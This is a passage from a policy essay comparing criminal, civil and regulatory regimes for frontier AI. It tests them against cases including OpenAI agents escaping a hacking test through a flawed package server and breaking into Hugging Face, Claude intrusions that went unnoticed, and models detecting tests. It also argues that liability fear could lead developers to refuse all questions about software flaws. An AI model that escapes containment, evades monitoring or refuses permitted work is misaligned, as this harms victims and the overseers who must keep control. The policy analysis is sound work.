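The proposal also leaves two difficult choices to legislators. The first is how much harm should count, which Slabe doesn't specify. A threshold of many deaths or billions of dollars would miss an intrusion like July's, while a very low one could turn an ordinary software fault into a criminal case. The second is how to define reasonable precautions more fully. Juries can judge anti-fraud procedures against government guidance and long experience in accounting. With frontier AI, they would hear expert witnesses disagree about whether a company should have read its agents' reasoning or how quickly it should have been able to stop them. An engineering code for test networks, monitoring and shutdown would give juries a definite standard to apply, so the offence would probably work better alongside such a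 code than in place of one.

### Executives who did not know

A company can treat a fine as a cost borne by its shareholders, but a chief executive has to serve a prison sentence personally. Two Supreme Court decisions show how far American law can go in convicting executives for violations they neither committed nor knew about.

*United States v. Dotterweich* (1943) concerned a Buffalo company that had repackaged and shipped adulterated and misbranded drugs. The jury could not agree about the company but convicted its president, and the Supreme Court upheld the conviction by five votes to four. The majority thought it fairer to put the risk on people who could find out about the hazards of their business than on a public that could not.

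*United States v. Park* (1975) concerned the president of a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Food inspectors found rodents in the company's Baltimore warehouse, warned the company, and found them again at a later inspection. Park said he had asked dependable subordinates to deal with the problem. The Court upheld his conviction because he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation. An executive who was powerless to prevent it would have a defence.

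Congress could extend this rule to frontier AI, but it would first have to define a violation, such as running a dangerous test without monitoring. That definition would matter more than the rule itself. An executive can't control what a model will do next, but can make sure that staff switch on the monitoring software and that someone has the authority to stop the test. If no known precaution would work, the executive could claim to have been powerless, but a prosecutor could fairly reply that the company did not have to run the test.

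Penalties without proof of fault would probably have to stay modest. Park was fined $250. In 2016 an appeals court upheld three-month jail sentences for two egg company executives after a salmonella outbreak, and even those sentences divided the judges. Legislators usually require fault for much longer sentences. Slabe helped introduce workplace manslaughter offences in Australia that carry up to 25 years in prison for company officers, but only when negligence has caused a death.

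### Florida's investigation of OpenAI

Florida is trying to apply existing criminal law to an AI company. In April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. A year later the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI after prosecutors reviewed the suspect's conversations with ChatGPT. According to FOX 13 News' *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes* (2026), Uthmeier says the suspect asked ChatGPT what gun and ammunition to use, when to go to the campus and when he would find the most people there.

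Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier has launched a criminal investigation into OpenAI and ChatGPT, saying, "If ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder" (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, 2026). His legal theory relies on Florida law, which treats anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime as equally guilty of it. The state subpoenaed OpenAI's policies on users who threaten to harm themselves or others, its rules on reporting crimes to the police, and lists of its managers and of the employees who work on ChatGPT.

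Just Security explains that aiding and abetting usually requires intending the crime to succeed, not just knowingly helping, and compares two prosecutions. Backpage, a classified advertising website, had edited prostitution advertisements to hide what they were selling and coached advertisers on getting past its moderators. This exposed its executives to serious criminal liability, and several pleaded guilty or were convicted. FedEx had allegedly kept delivering drugs for illegal online pharmacies despite repeated warnings, but it gave them the same service as its other customers. The government dropped that case four days into the trial.

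OpenAI's position partly resembles both Backpage's and FedEx's. As Uthmeier describes them, ChatGPT's answers were detailed and specific, like Backpage's editing. But like FedEx, OpenAI offers the same service to millions of people with innocent purposes, and its employees may never have seen the conversation. To convict the company, Florida would have to find someone at OpenAI who wanted the crime to happen, or persuade a court to relax the rule. This helps explain why investigators are now looking at what executives knew about the chatbot's behaviour and what they intended by certain design choices.

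On 8 September Uthmeier also proposed changing the law to impose criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots engage in crimes. The penalties would include large fines, payments to victims, a court-appointed monitor and, in some cases, suspension of the business. The proposal was still at an early stage, and he expected to issue more subpoenas. A new statute would be easier to defend than the murder theory if it specified what a company must do wrong to be guilty. A rule that attributed a chatbot's words directly to its developer would have the same weakness as Diamantis's repair, because the developer's safeguards would not affect its guilt.

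Florida has a separate civil case dating to 1 June (Rohrer, 2026, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*). On 28 September, Uthmeier asked the court in that case for a temporary injunction against OpenAI, arguing that the company had admitted it could not regulate its own technology (Perry, 2026, *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*). No criminal charges against OpenAI had become public by early December.

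### When no fine is large enough

Economists usually treat a criminal penalty as a price that an offender may or may not have to pay. If *G* is the gain from an offence, *p* the probability of conviction and *F* the penalty, the offence doesn't pay when

*p* × *F* > *G*, or *F* > *G*/*p*

Suppose a developer can gain $1 billion by skipping safety work, and has a 10% chance of conviction if it does. The penalty has to exceed

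$1 billion ÷ 0.10 = $10 billion

If the chance of conviction is only 2%, the penalty must exceed $50 billion. In 2024, TD Bank agreed to pay about $3 billion, an exceptionally large sum, to settle criminal and civil cases over its money-laundering controls. Most companies can't pay $50 billion, and once a penalty would take everything a company has, raising it further adds no deterrence.

Bankruptcy also weakens the incentive to prevent very large harms. For example, a developer worth $100 billion might have a model with a 2% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, and a $2 billion precaution might halve that chance to 1%. The precaution would save society an expected $10 billion (1% of $1 trillion), but it would save the developer at most an expected $1 billion, because the developer can't lose more than the $100 billion it is worth. Even if conviction were certain, a developer that cared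 only about money would not pay for the precaution.

By the time a company is convicted, it may have nothing left to take as punishment. In 2018 an English jury convicted Skansen Interiors, a small refurbishment company, of failing to prevent bribery, but the judge imposed no penalty because the company had stopped trading years earlier and had no assets.

Prison helps with some of this, because executives can be jailed even if their company is bankrupt. It does less to deter people who believe that the risk is tiny, or that a less careful competitor will take it if they don't. No threat of punishment after the event can deter anyone from causing a catastrophe that would destroy the courts or kill everyone who might bring the case. The probability of conviction would be zero, and so would *p* × *F*, however severe the penalty.

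### Punishing the risk instead of the harm

Criminal law typically forbids dangerous conduct itself when punishment after the harm would come too late. The police can arrest a drunk driver who has not hit anyone. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on 23 September, applies this approach to AI. People who tried to violate or evade its prohibitions could go to prison for up to 20 years, a term that Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, compare with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what they call the "corporate death penalty".

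The bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause work on other advanced AI until a new federal department had staff and rules. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, explains that the pause would cover systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

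A developer can calculate its training compute in advance, so a ban on training above 10²⁵ operations gives fair warning of what is criminal. The ban on superintelligence is much less clear. The sponsors' summary covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. Prosecutors could argue that several models on sale in 2026 already fit that description. The alternative definition, a system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity, describes the danger more directly but is even harder to test. A developer might honestly not know whether the ban covers its model until it has already trained it.

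Criminal courts can deal with uranium more easily than with AI, because a laboratory can measure how enriched the uranium is. A workable AI offence would probably have to punish violations of an equally definite rule, such as a compute limit, an order to stop or a licence condition. Criminal law would then enforce one of the other templates.

The Associated Press report *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (Fortune, 2026) says that several current employees of leading AI companies support the bill, but that it is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

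### Paying for harm without fault

Civil law can hold developers responsible without treating them as criminals. In a civil case the victim sues for compensation, usually has to prove only that the claim is more likely true than not, and sometimes does not have to prove fault. For example, a person who keeps a tiger must pay for any harm it does, however strong the cage was. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argues that developing frontier AI should also be treated as an abnormally dangerous activity. Under this rule, OpenAI would owe compensation for the damage its agents did in July, regardless of its safeguards.

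The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* is a model bill for American states that applies strict liability to the largest harms. It would cover incidents that killed at least 100 people, seriously injured or sickened at least 500, caused more than $1 billion of property damage or significantly disrupted critical infrastructure. Developers could not use a model's autonomous or unexpected behavior as a defense. For five years after publishing a model's weights, they would also remain liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes involving those weights, including catastrophes caused by models that others derived from them. Contracts that shifted this liability to customers would be void.

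Legislators in Illinois considered almost the opposite in 2026. Senate Bill 3444, which OpenAI supported, would shield a developer from liability for harms on a similar scale unless it had caused them intentionally or recklessly, provided that it had published safety and transparency reports. The rules would produce very different results for the same accident:

| Rule | Developer took reasonable care | Developer was careless | Developer was reckless |
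|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute's bill (civil) | Pays | Pays | Pays |
| Slabe's offence (criminal) | Not guilty, if it can prove its care | Guilty | Guilty |
| Illinois bill (civil) | Protected, if it published its reports | Protected, if it published its reports | Pays |

The shield is hardest to justify in the middle column. A developer could publish an impressive safety report, carelessly fail to follow it and owe nothing to the families of 100 people killed as a result. Supporters can argue that unlimited liability would drive out smaller developers and that clear reporting duties are better than unpredictable juries. Those arguments support limiting how much developers pay, or requiring them to insure, more than they support excusing carelessness.

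Slabe thinks strict liability makes sense for compensation but not for serious crimes. Convicting a company that had done everything right would weaken the condemnation a conviction is meant to express. It could also deter useful work, because AI, unlike the transport of nuclear waste, has a wide range of benefits. Strict civil liability deters some of that work too, but the developer can at least weigh the expected cost against the expected profit.

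Civil liability, like fines, falls short when the harm exceeds what the developer can pay. The Future of Life Institute's bill states that no victim or customer could absorb or insure against catastrophic harms, but it does not require developers to carry insurance or set money aside. Insurance might help somewhat, since an insurer could demand precautions in return for a lower premium. Participants at the Law-Following AI workshop were divided on this, and the sceptics pointed out that insurance doesn't seem to have improved cybersecurity much.

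Weil has suggested collecting some of the money early, after accidents small enough for the developer to pay for. Suppose an agent does $10 million of damage, and the same carelessness had a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster instead. The expected cost of that disaster was $1 billion, so a court could add $1 billion in punitive damages, which American courts sometimes award on top of compensation to punish a defendant. The developer would have a reason to worry about near misses. But the award depends on a probability that nobody can estimate with any confidence. It would also be 100 times the actual damage, and the Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely reach even ten times the compensation.

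### Knowing that something will go wrong

Recklessness and negligence both depend on what a defendant foresaw or should have foreseen. Frontier developers are unusual in that they can be almost certain some failures will happen without knowing which ones. If a system handled 10 million tasks a day and caused harm in one in a million, the chance of a day without harm would be about one in 22,000.

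Under the Model Penal Code, people act knowingly if they are practically certain that their conduct will cause a particular result. A literal reading would make the developer a knowing offender every day, along with every large carmaker, since carmakers are practically certain that some of their cars will kill people. Courts avoid this conclusion by asking whether the risk was justified, what the defendant did about it, and whether the defendant was aware of a more specific danger.

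Two cases described in Just Security show how specific the danger has to be for criminal liability. After a fire in the fuel tank of a Ford Pinto killed three people, Indiana prosecuted Ford for reckless homicide, claiming that executives had known about the design flaw and left it alone to save money. The jury acquitted the company. When a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company operating the car and instead charged the backup driver, who had been distracted by a streaming device. This result suggests that junior staff who monitor AI tests could be charged when their employers are not.

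Marjorie Knoller, by contrast, kept two large dogs that had threatened people or other dogs, or got out of control, about 30 times. Several people had warned her, and she admitted that she wasn't strong enough to hold them. She still walked them unmuzzled through her California apartment building, where they killed a neighbour. A jury convicted her of murder. She had not known whom the dogs would attack, or when, but the California Supreme Court held that it was enough for her to know that her conduct endangered someone's life.

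Whether a developer was reckless depends largely on how the court describes the risk. It was foreseeable for years that some AI system would do some harm, so a description that broad would make all AI development reckless. Almost every developer would be excused if the court asked only about the risk that agents would attack Hugging Face to learn about a scoring program, because hardly anyone could have foreseen that. A court could choose a description between these two and ask whether the developer knew that an agent with weakened safeguards might get onto the internet during a hacking test and break into a real system. Before 2026 a developer might have persuaded a jury that it did not know this. That would be much harder now, especially for a company with a record of similar escapes, so California's allegation that OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing could matter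 a great deal.

This way of judging fault gives developers a reason to test less, because every test that reveals a dangerous tendency also produces evidence that the company knew about it. The rule on deliberate ignorance helps only if prosecutors can show that the company already suspected the danger. Slabe's offence deals with the problem better, because a developer that hadn't tested its model would struggle to prove that it had taken reasonable care.

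## The regimes tested on the same four cases

Most regimes look good when their supporters choose the example. To compare them fairly, all five should face the same four cases:

1. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escape from an internal test and break into Hugging Face.
2. A government that belongs to no AI agreement secretly trains a model with 10²⁶ operations, using 100,000 advanced chips.
3. A dominant developer gives a hospital software firm a week's notice that it will lose access to the model its product runs on.
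4. A model that passed all 3,000 of its safety tests tells a nurse to give a dangerous dose, a mistake it makes about once in 5 million answers.

The comparison generously assumes that each regime is fully in force, with the staff and powers its supporters want.

| Regime | Escape from a test | Undeclared training run | Customer cut off | Rare harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear-style safeguards | Inspectors would see nothing wrong | Analysts might spot the site during construction; governments could withhold chips | No role | No role |
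| Utility regulation | No role | No role | The commission would hear within days and could order service to continue | The commission might get complaints but miss the pattern |
| Engineering code | Inspectors could find faults before the test and stop it | No authority | Inspectors could have required a backup | Logs would help trace the error after the first reports |
| Approval before release | Officials would miss it if their powers began at release; resident examiners might see warning signs weeks earlier | No authority | No duty to help | The regulator would notice after several reports and could restrict the model |
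| Criminal law | Police would hear from the victim; prosecutors would have to prove fault | Prosecutors could charge chip smugglers at home | Rarely a crime | Prosecutors could act after a serious injury, but a careful developer would have a defence |
| Still undone | Making good the victim's losses | Stopping the run | Finding an equally good replacement | Helping those harmed before anyone saw the pattern |

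### The escape from a test

An engineering code offers the earliest chance to prevent the July intrusion, but its rule on test networks might not have been enough. According to OpenAI, the test environment had no direct internet access but was linked to an internal server that fetched software packages from outside. The agents found a previously unknown flaw in that server. A strict inspector would have forbidden the link, but a more lenient one might have checked the server for known flaws, found none and approved the test. The rule on monitoring would probably have helped more, because any inspector could have seen that the monitoring software was off.

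One round of repairs may not be enough. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports another escape in September, after OpenAI had already upgraded its security. A code would therefore have to require a new containment test after each repair.

Approval tied to release would have missed the research model that did most of the damage, and California's reporting law has a similar gap. At a hearing on 10 August, a state official said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. Arnold and Llerena explain that only one reportable category doesn't require actual harm. It covers a model that deceives its developer, but only if the deception undermines the developer's controls or monitoring, happens outside a test designed to elicit it, and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A developer could dispute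 whether an incident meets each condition, and officials would need the details of the incident to respond.

Large developers must also send Cal OES, the state's emergency services office, summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. That requirement covers unreleased models, but a periodic summary would not have revealed an escape in progress. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI now wants the state to strengthen the law. In Europe, Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the Commission's inquiry think the escapes could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

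Criminal prosecution would come last and might fail. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, see a plausible case under the part of the federal hacking law that punishes recklessly causing damage, because OpenAI had weakened the models' safeguards and given them a hacking task on a network with a link to the outside. But the same provision also requires that someone intentionally accessed a computer without permission. Cohen and colleagues cite the 1991 appeal of Robert Morris, whose self-copying program had spread through university, government and military computers without further direction from him. The court upheld his conviction, but Morris had meant the program to enter other people's computers. British law may have a similar gap. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* asks whether it should be an offence to negligently or recklessly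 release a system that can cause such harm.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, but regulators can't count on victims to notice intrusions. Cohen and colleagues note that two of the three organisations in Anthropic's first disclosure had not noticed that Claude had broken in.

### The undeclared training run

If each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and training uses 40% of that capacity, the secret run takes

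10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

Building the data centre would take much longer, so other governments would be most likely to notice it during construction. Satellite images might show the site, and a chip register might show where the hardware had gone. Inspectors could not enter without the government's consent, and outsiders would have little idea what the finished model could do. Other countries could stop selling it chips, but a government that already had all 100,000 could finish the run anyway.

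A state could also join an agreement and later leave it. Rost points out that the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows withdrawal on 90 days' notice, as North Korea did in 2003, and that the protocol giving inspectors wider access is voluntary. If an AI treaty had the same exit clause, the other members would have 90 days to respond before the state could lawfully start the training run, which could finish a month after that.

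The three domestic regimes that depend on inspectors or commissions have no authority over a foreign government. Criminal law could reach companies and smugglers who supplied the chips from countries that banned the trade. Convicting them might deter future suppliers but would not stop this run.

### The customer cut off

The hospital software firm could complain to a utility commission on the day it received the notice. If the firm needs three months to move to another model, the commission must be able to act within a week, before it has fully investigated, and order the developer to continue service.

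Without such a commission, the firm would have to rely on its contract and on competition law. Software contracts often favour the supplier. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* explains that developers typically offer their products "as is" and disclaim all liability. American courts are also reluctant to make a company keep dealing with a rival, and the firm could easily go out of business before a lawsuit ended.

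Approval before release could make the firm's position worse, because if a regulator had approved its product with one model, the firm might need a new approval to switch to another. An engineering code could help by requiring hospitals to test a backup in advance, but the commission would still be the only body with a clear duty to deal with the developer's refusal.

### The rare harmful answer

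The chance that 3,000 representative tests would reveal the dangerous answer is about

3,000 ÷ 5,000,000 = 0.06%

so the approval regulator would almost certainly let the model through. If the model gives 10 million answers a day, it makes the mistake about twice a day, usually in different hospitals. Suppose staff report one case in 20. A report then arrives every ten days, and an official who needs five similar reports to see a pattern gets them after 50 days and about 100 dangerous answers. Nurses may catch many of these before anyone is hurt.

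The approval regulator still does better than most of the others, because it collects reports centrally and can restrict a product. But Rost notes that the FDA relies heavily on manufacturers to report problems with medical devices after authorisation. The logs an engineering code would require could greatly shorten the delay, because after the first confirmed report the developer could search them for similar answers instead of waiting for four more nurses to complain.

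A developer can correct a model on its own servers much faster than a drug company can recall pills, though the correction may introduce a new mistake. The developer can't correct copies of published weights that other people run. Criminal law is of little further use if the developer tested sensibly and responded promptly. The injured patients would need civil law for compensation.

### Rost's ratings as an outside check

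Rost's comparison of six existing arrangements is a useful check because it uses different criteria and a different method. Rost asks of each one:

- whether it gives people reasons they could reasonably accept (legitimacy)
- whether someone can examine conduct, demand an explanation and impose consequences (accountability)
- whether outsiders can correct or stop the system (corrigibility)
- whether the people affected can effectively challenge decisions (non-domination)
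- whether authority sits at the lowest level that can use it effectively (subsidiarity)
- whether the arrangement keeps working when part of it fails (resilience)

| Criterion | Sentencing software in US courts | FDA rules for AI medical devices | EU AI Act | IAEA safeguards | UK AISI | AI companies' voluntary commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Failing |
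| Accountability | Strained | Strong | Strained | Strong | Adequate | Failing |
| Corrigibility | Adequate | Strong | Adequate | Strained | Failing | Strained |
| Non-domination | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Strained | Strained | Failing |
| Subsidiarity | Adequate | Adequate | Adequate | Strong | Adequate | Strained |
| Resilience | Adequate | Strained | Adequate | Adequate | Strained | Failing |

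All 36 ratings are the judgments of one analyst, who also designed the criteria. They cover only two of the five regimes at all closely, since Rost does not rate utility commissions, engineering codes or criminal law. The FDA column concerns medical devices, about three-quarters of them in radiology. The FDA had authorised no device based on generative AI, so its good ratings are weak evidence of how it would handle a frontier model.

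Allowing for those limits, Rost's ratings mostly agree with the four cases. The IAEA does well on accountability and poorly on corrigibility, which fits the second case, where inspectors might expose the secret data centre but could not close it. The FDA does well on corrigibility because it can recall a product. Its strong rating for accountability looks a little generous in the wrong-dose case, where the FDA would depend on reports that manufacturers choose to send.

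Rost also observes that officials can order a system to shut down without understanding how it works. UK AISI has more expertise in frontier models than the FDA but, unlike the FDA, has no power to block a release. An AI regulator would need both the power to intervene and enough expertise to know when to use it.

The FDA has another method that might suit models that change often. A manufacturer can specify which changes it plans to make to a device and how it will test them, and the FDA can approve the plan along with the product. Only changes outside the plan need another review. Rost thinks frontier developers could work under similar plans but warns that a model able to detect tests might defeat the plan's limits.

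### Using several regimes at once

The regimes overlap little in the table of cases, which makes combining them attractive. American nuclear power stations already answer to federal safety inspectors, state utility commissions and prosecutors, each with a fairly distinct job.

With AI, the authorities' jobs would overlap more. Officials responsible for safety, competition and crime might all want records of the same escape, each with a different deadline and definition of an incident. Governments could reduce this duplication by accepting one report and sharing it. They would still have to decide what happens when two authorities give opposite orders.

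Suppose a utility commission orders a developer to serve the hospital software firm for another 90 days. On the second day, a safety agency discovers that the model helps attackers break into hospitals and orders the developer to withdraw it. The developer can't obey both orders. Anthropic's customers had a real version of this problem in June, when the US government made the company withdraw two models for more than two weeks. *A Three-Point Plan for AI Regulation* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) calls on political leaders to ensure fair and universal access to AI and to protect people from its exploitative uses. Both aims are reasonable, but a law that adopts them needs to say which duty comes first.

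The safety order should normally prevail, because a hospital can often work without a model for a few days, but an attack may do lasting damage. If an older model is safe enough, the developer could offer it in the meantime.

Liability can produce the same conflict without any official order. *Not Regulating AI Is Still a Regulatory Choice* (2026) argues that a company facing uncertain liability might block a whole category of useful requests rather than defend individual failures. A developer worried about lawsuits over hacking could refuse every question about software flaws, including questions from a hospital's security staff. A ban on discrimination between customers would not help if the developer refused every customer.

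Criminal law can also discourage the candid reports that safety officials need, since prosecutors may use them as evidence. Cohen and colleagues note that companies still have a reason to keep good records, because a documented risk analysis can be an effective defence against a charge of recklessness. This does not help a company whose records show that it ignored a warning. American aviation regulators partly avoid the problem by waiving penalties for pilots who promptly report certain accidental violations, though the waiver does not cover crimes or accidents. AI regulators could offer a similar waiver to companies that report near misses.

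### A single commission

A single agency responsible for AI could settle such conflicts. Sunstein (2026), a law professor at Harvard, proposes one in *The AI Regulatory Commission*. It would be a federal body, ideally with five members, that could investigate companies, require regular reports, make rules, impose fines and issue emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats. Courts could generally review its decisions. It might have to report on AI's risks within 90 days of its creation. Sunstein leaves open whether it should license developers or be funded by them, and calls the whole outline tentative.

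Such a commission could have examined OpenAI's internal tests before July. It could also have collected reports of wrong doses from every hospital. It would exchange information with foreign counterparts but have no power over a foreign government's secret project. Sunstein does not mention a duty to protect customers from losing access, but Congress could add one. A single agency would then have to balance that duty against safety, instead of two agencies issuing contradictory orders.

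The most serious objection is that a single commission would concentrate a lot of power in a body the president might control. Sunstein would prefer an independent agency but thinks recent Supreme Court decisions make it unlikely that Congress can create one. A president could publicly promise not to dismiss members without good cause, but nobody could enforce the promise. The White House could then press the commission to spare a friendly company or withdraw a critic's model. If developers captured the commission instead, there might be no other regulator to take over. Leaving states free to enforce their own laws would reduce that danger but cause some duplication.

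### Regulating the company

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) focuses more on whom the rules cover than on which agency enforces them. It proposes regulating large developers as a whole instead of particular models or uses. Its sample law applies to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. The duties could range from publishing information to undergoing constant inspection, as nuclear plants do.

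They cite banking as a precedent. A drug usually stays as safe as it was when it left the factory, but one failure inside a bank can make a sound financial product dangerous overnight. They think AI developers are like banks, because weak security, an unreliable employee or a badly run internal test can create a risk that no examination of a single model would reveal. In *The five-day gap*, Cameron draws a similar lesson from the Hugging Face intrusion and argues for governing the whole system through which a model can act.

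A spending threshold also avoids some questions about what compute to count. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model and another 3 × 10²⁵ to generate its training data. The model exceeds a threshold of 10²⁶ only if officials count both. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that states could answer such questions differently, so that one state's law would cover a model that another's did not. They also note that OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024, outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding but almost certainly fell below the thresholds then under discussion.

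This approach would suit the July incident well, because the company's duties would not depend on whether it meant to release the model. Developers could try to avoid the rules by dividing their spending among subsidiaries, but Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the law already has ways to treat related companies as one. Regulators would probably notice such a split, since only five to ten American firms are at the frontier.

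The harder problem is a dangerous model from a company that spends too little to reach the threshold. A follower may match a $1 billion model a couple of years later for a small fraction of the cost, far below it. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer for dangerous models behind the frontier, but suggest investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, partly with help from frontier models. Their plan would give society time to prepare while only a few companies had a dangerous ability, but other rules would have to cover the companies that acquired it later.

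### Relying on existing law

Zephyr Teachout, a law professor, distrusts proposals for an AI-specific regime, partly because AI companies are asking for one. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), she argues that new regulatory regimes are far easier for companies to control than old ones. She would strengthen liability, consumer protection and criminal law, and let state attorneys general and private citizens enforce them, so that companies could not control enforcement by capturing one federal agency. She accepts additional safety laws that build on existing law rather than replace it.

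Teachout's approach works best in the wrong-dose case. She points out that lawsuits over missing warnings forced drug companies to disclose risks that regulators had overlooked, and that liability made cars safer. A patient's lawyer has a strong incentive to look for other victims and can demand internal records, so a lawsuit could expose a dangerous pattern even if the regulator was understaffed or too close to the developer.

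Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, also prefers long-standing legal principles to rules written for a new technology. But Teachout thinks AI companies face too little law, while Dickinson fears that frightened legislators will suppress experiments and entrench established companies.

Existing law may be less ready than Teachout suggests. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* warns that courts and states may lack the resources, knowledge and uniformity to set clear standards while safety practices are still changing. Hyperdimensional adds that lawyers have struggled to define reasonable care in software development. Judges could define it case by case, as they did with cars, but that would take many accidents.

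Teachout also expects investors to refuse to fund companies whose products carry high liability, which would stop dangerous projects before any accident. Technology companies are investing hundreds of billions of dollars in AI, which suggests that this hasn't happened so far. Stronger liability might deter investors from funding projects that risk harms a company could be made to pay for, but it would do much less about a catastrophe whose damages exceeded the company's assets.
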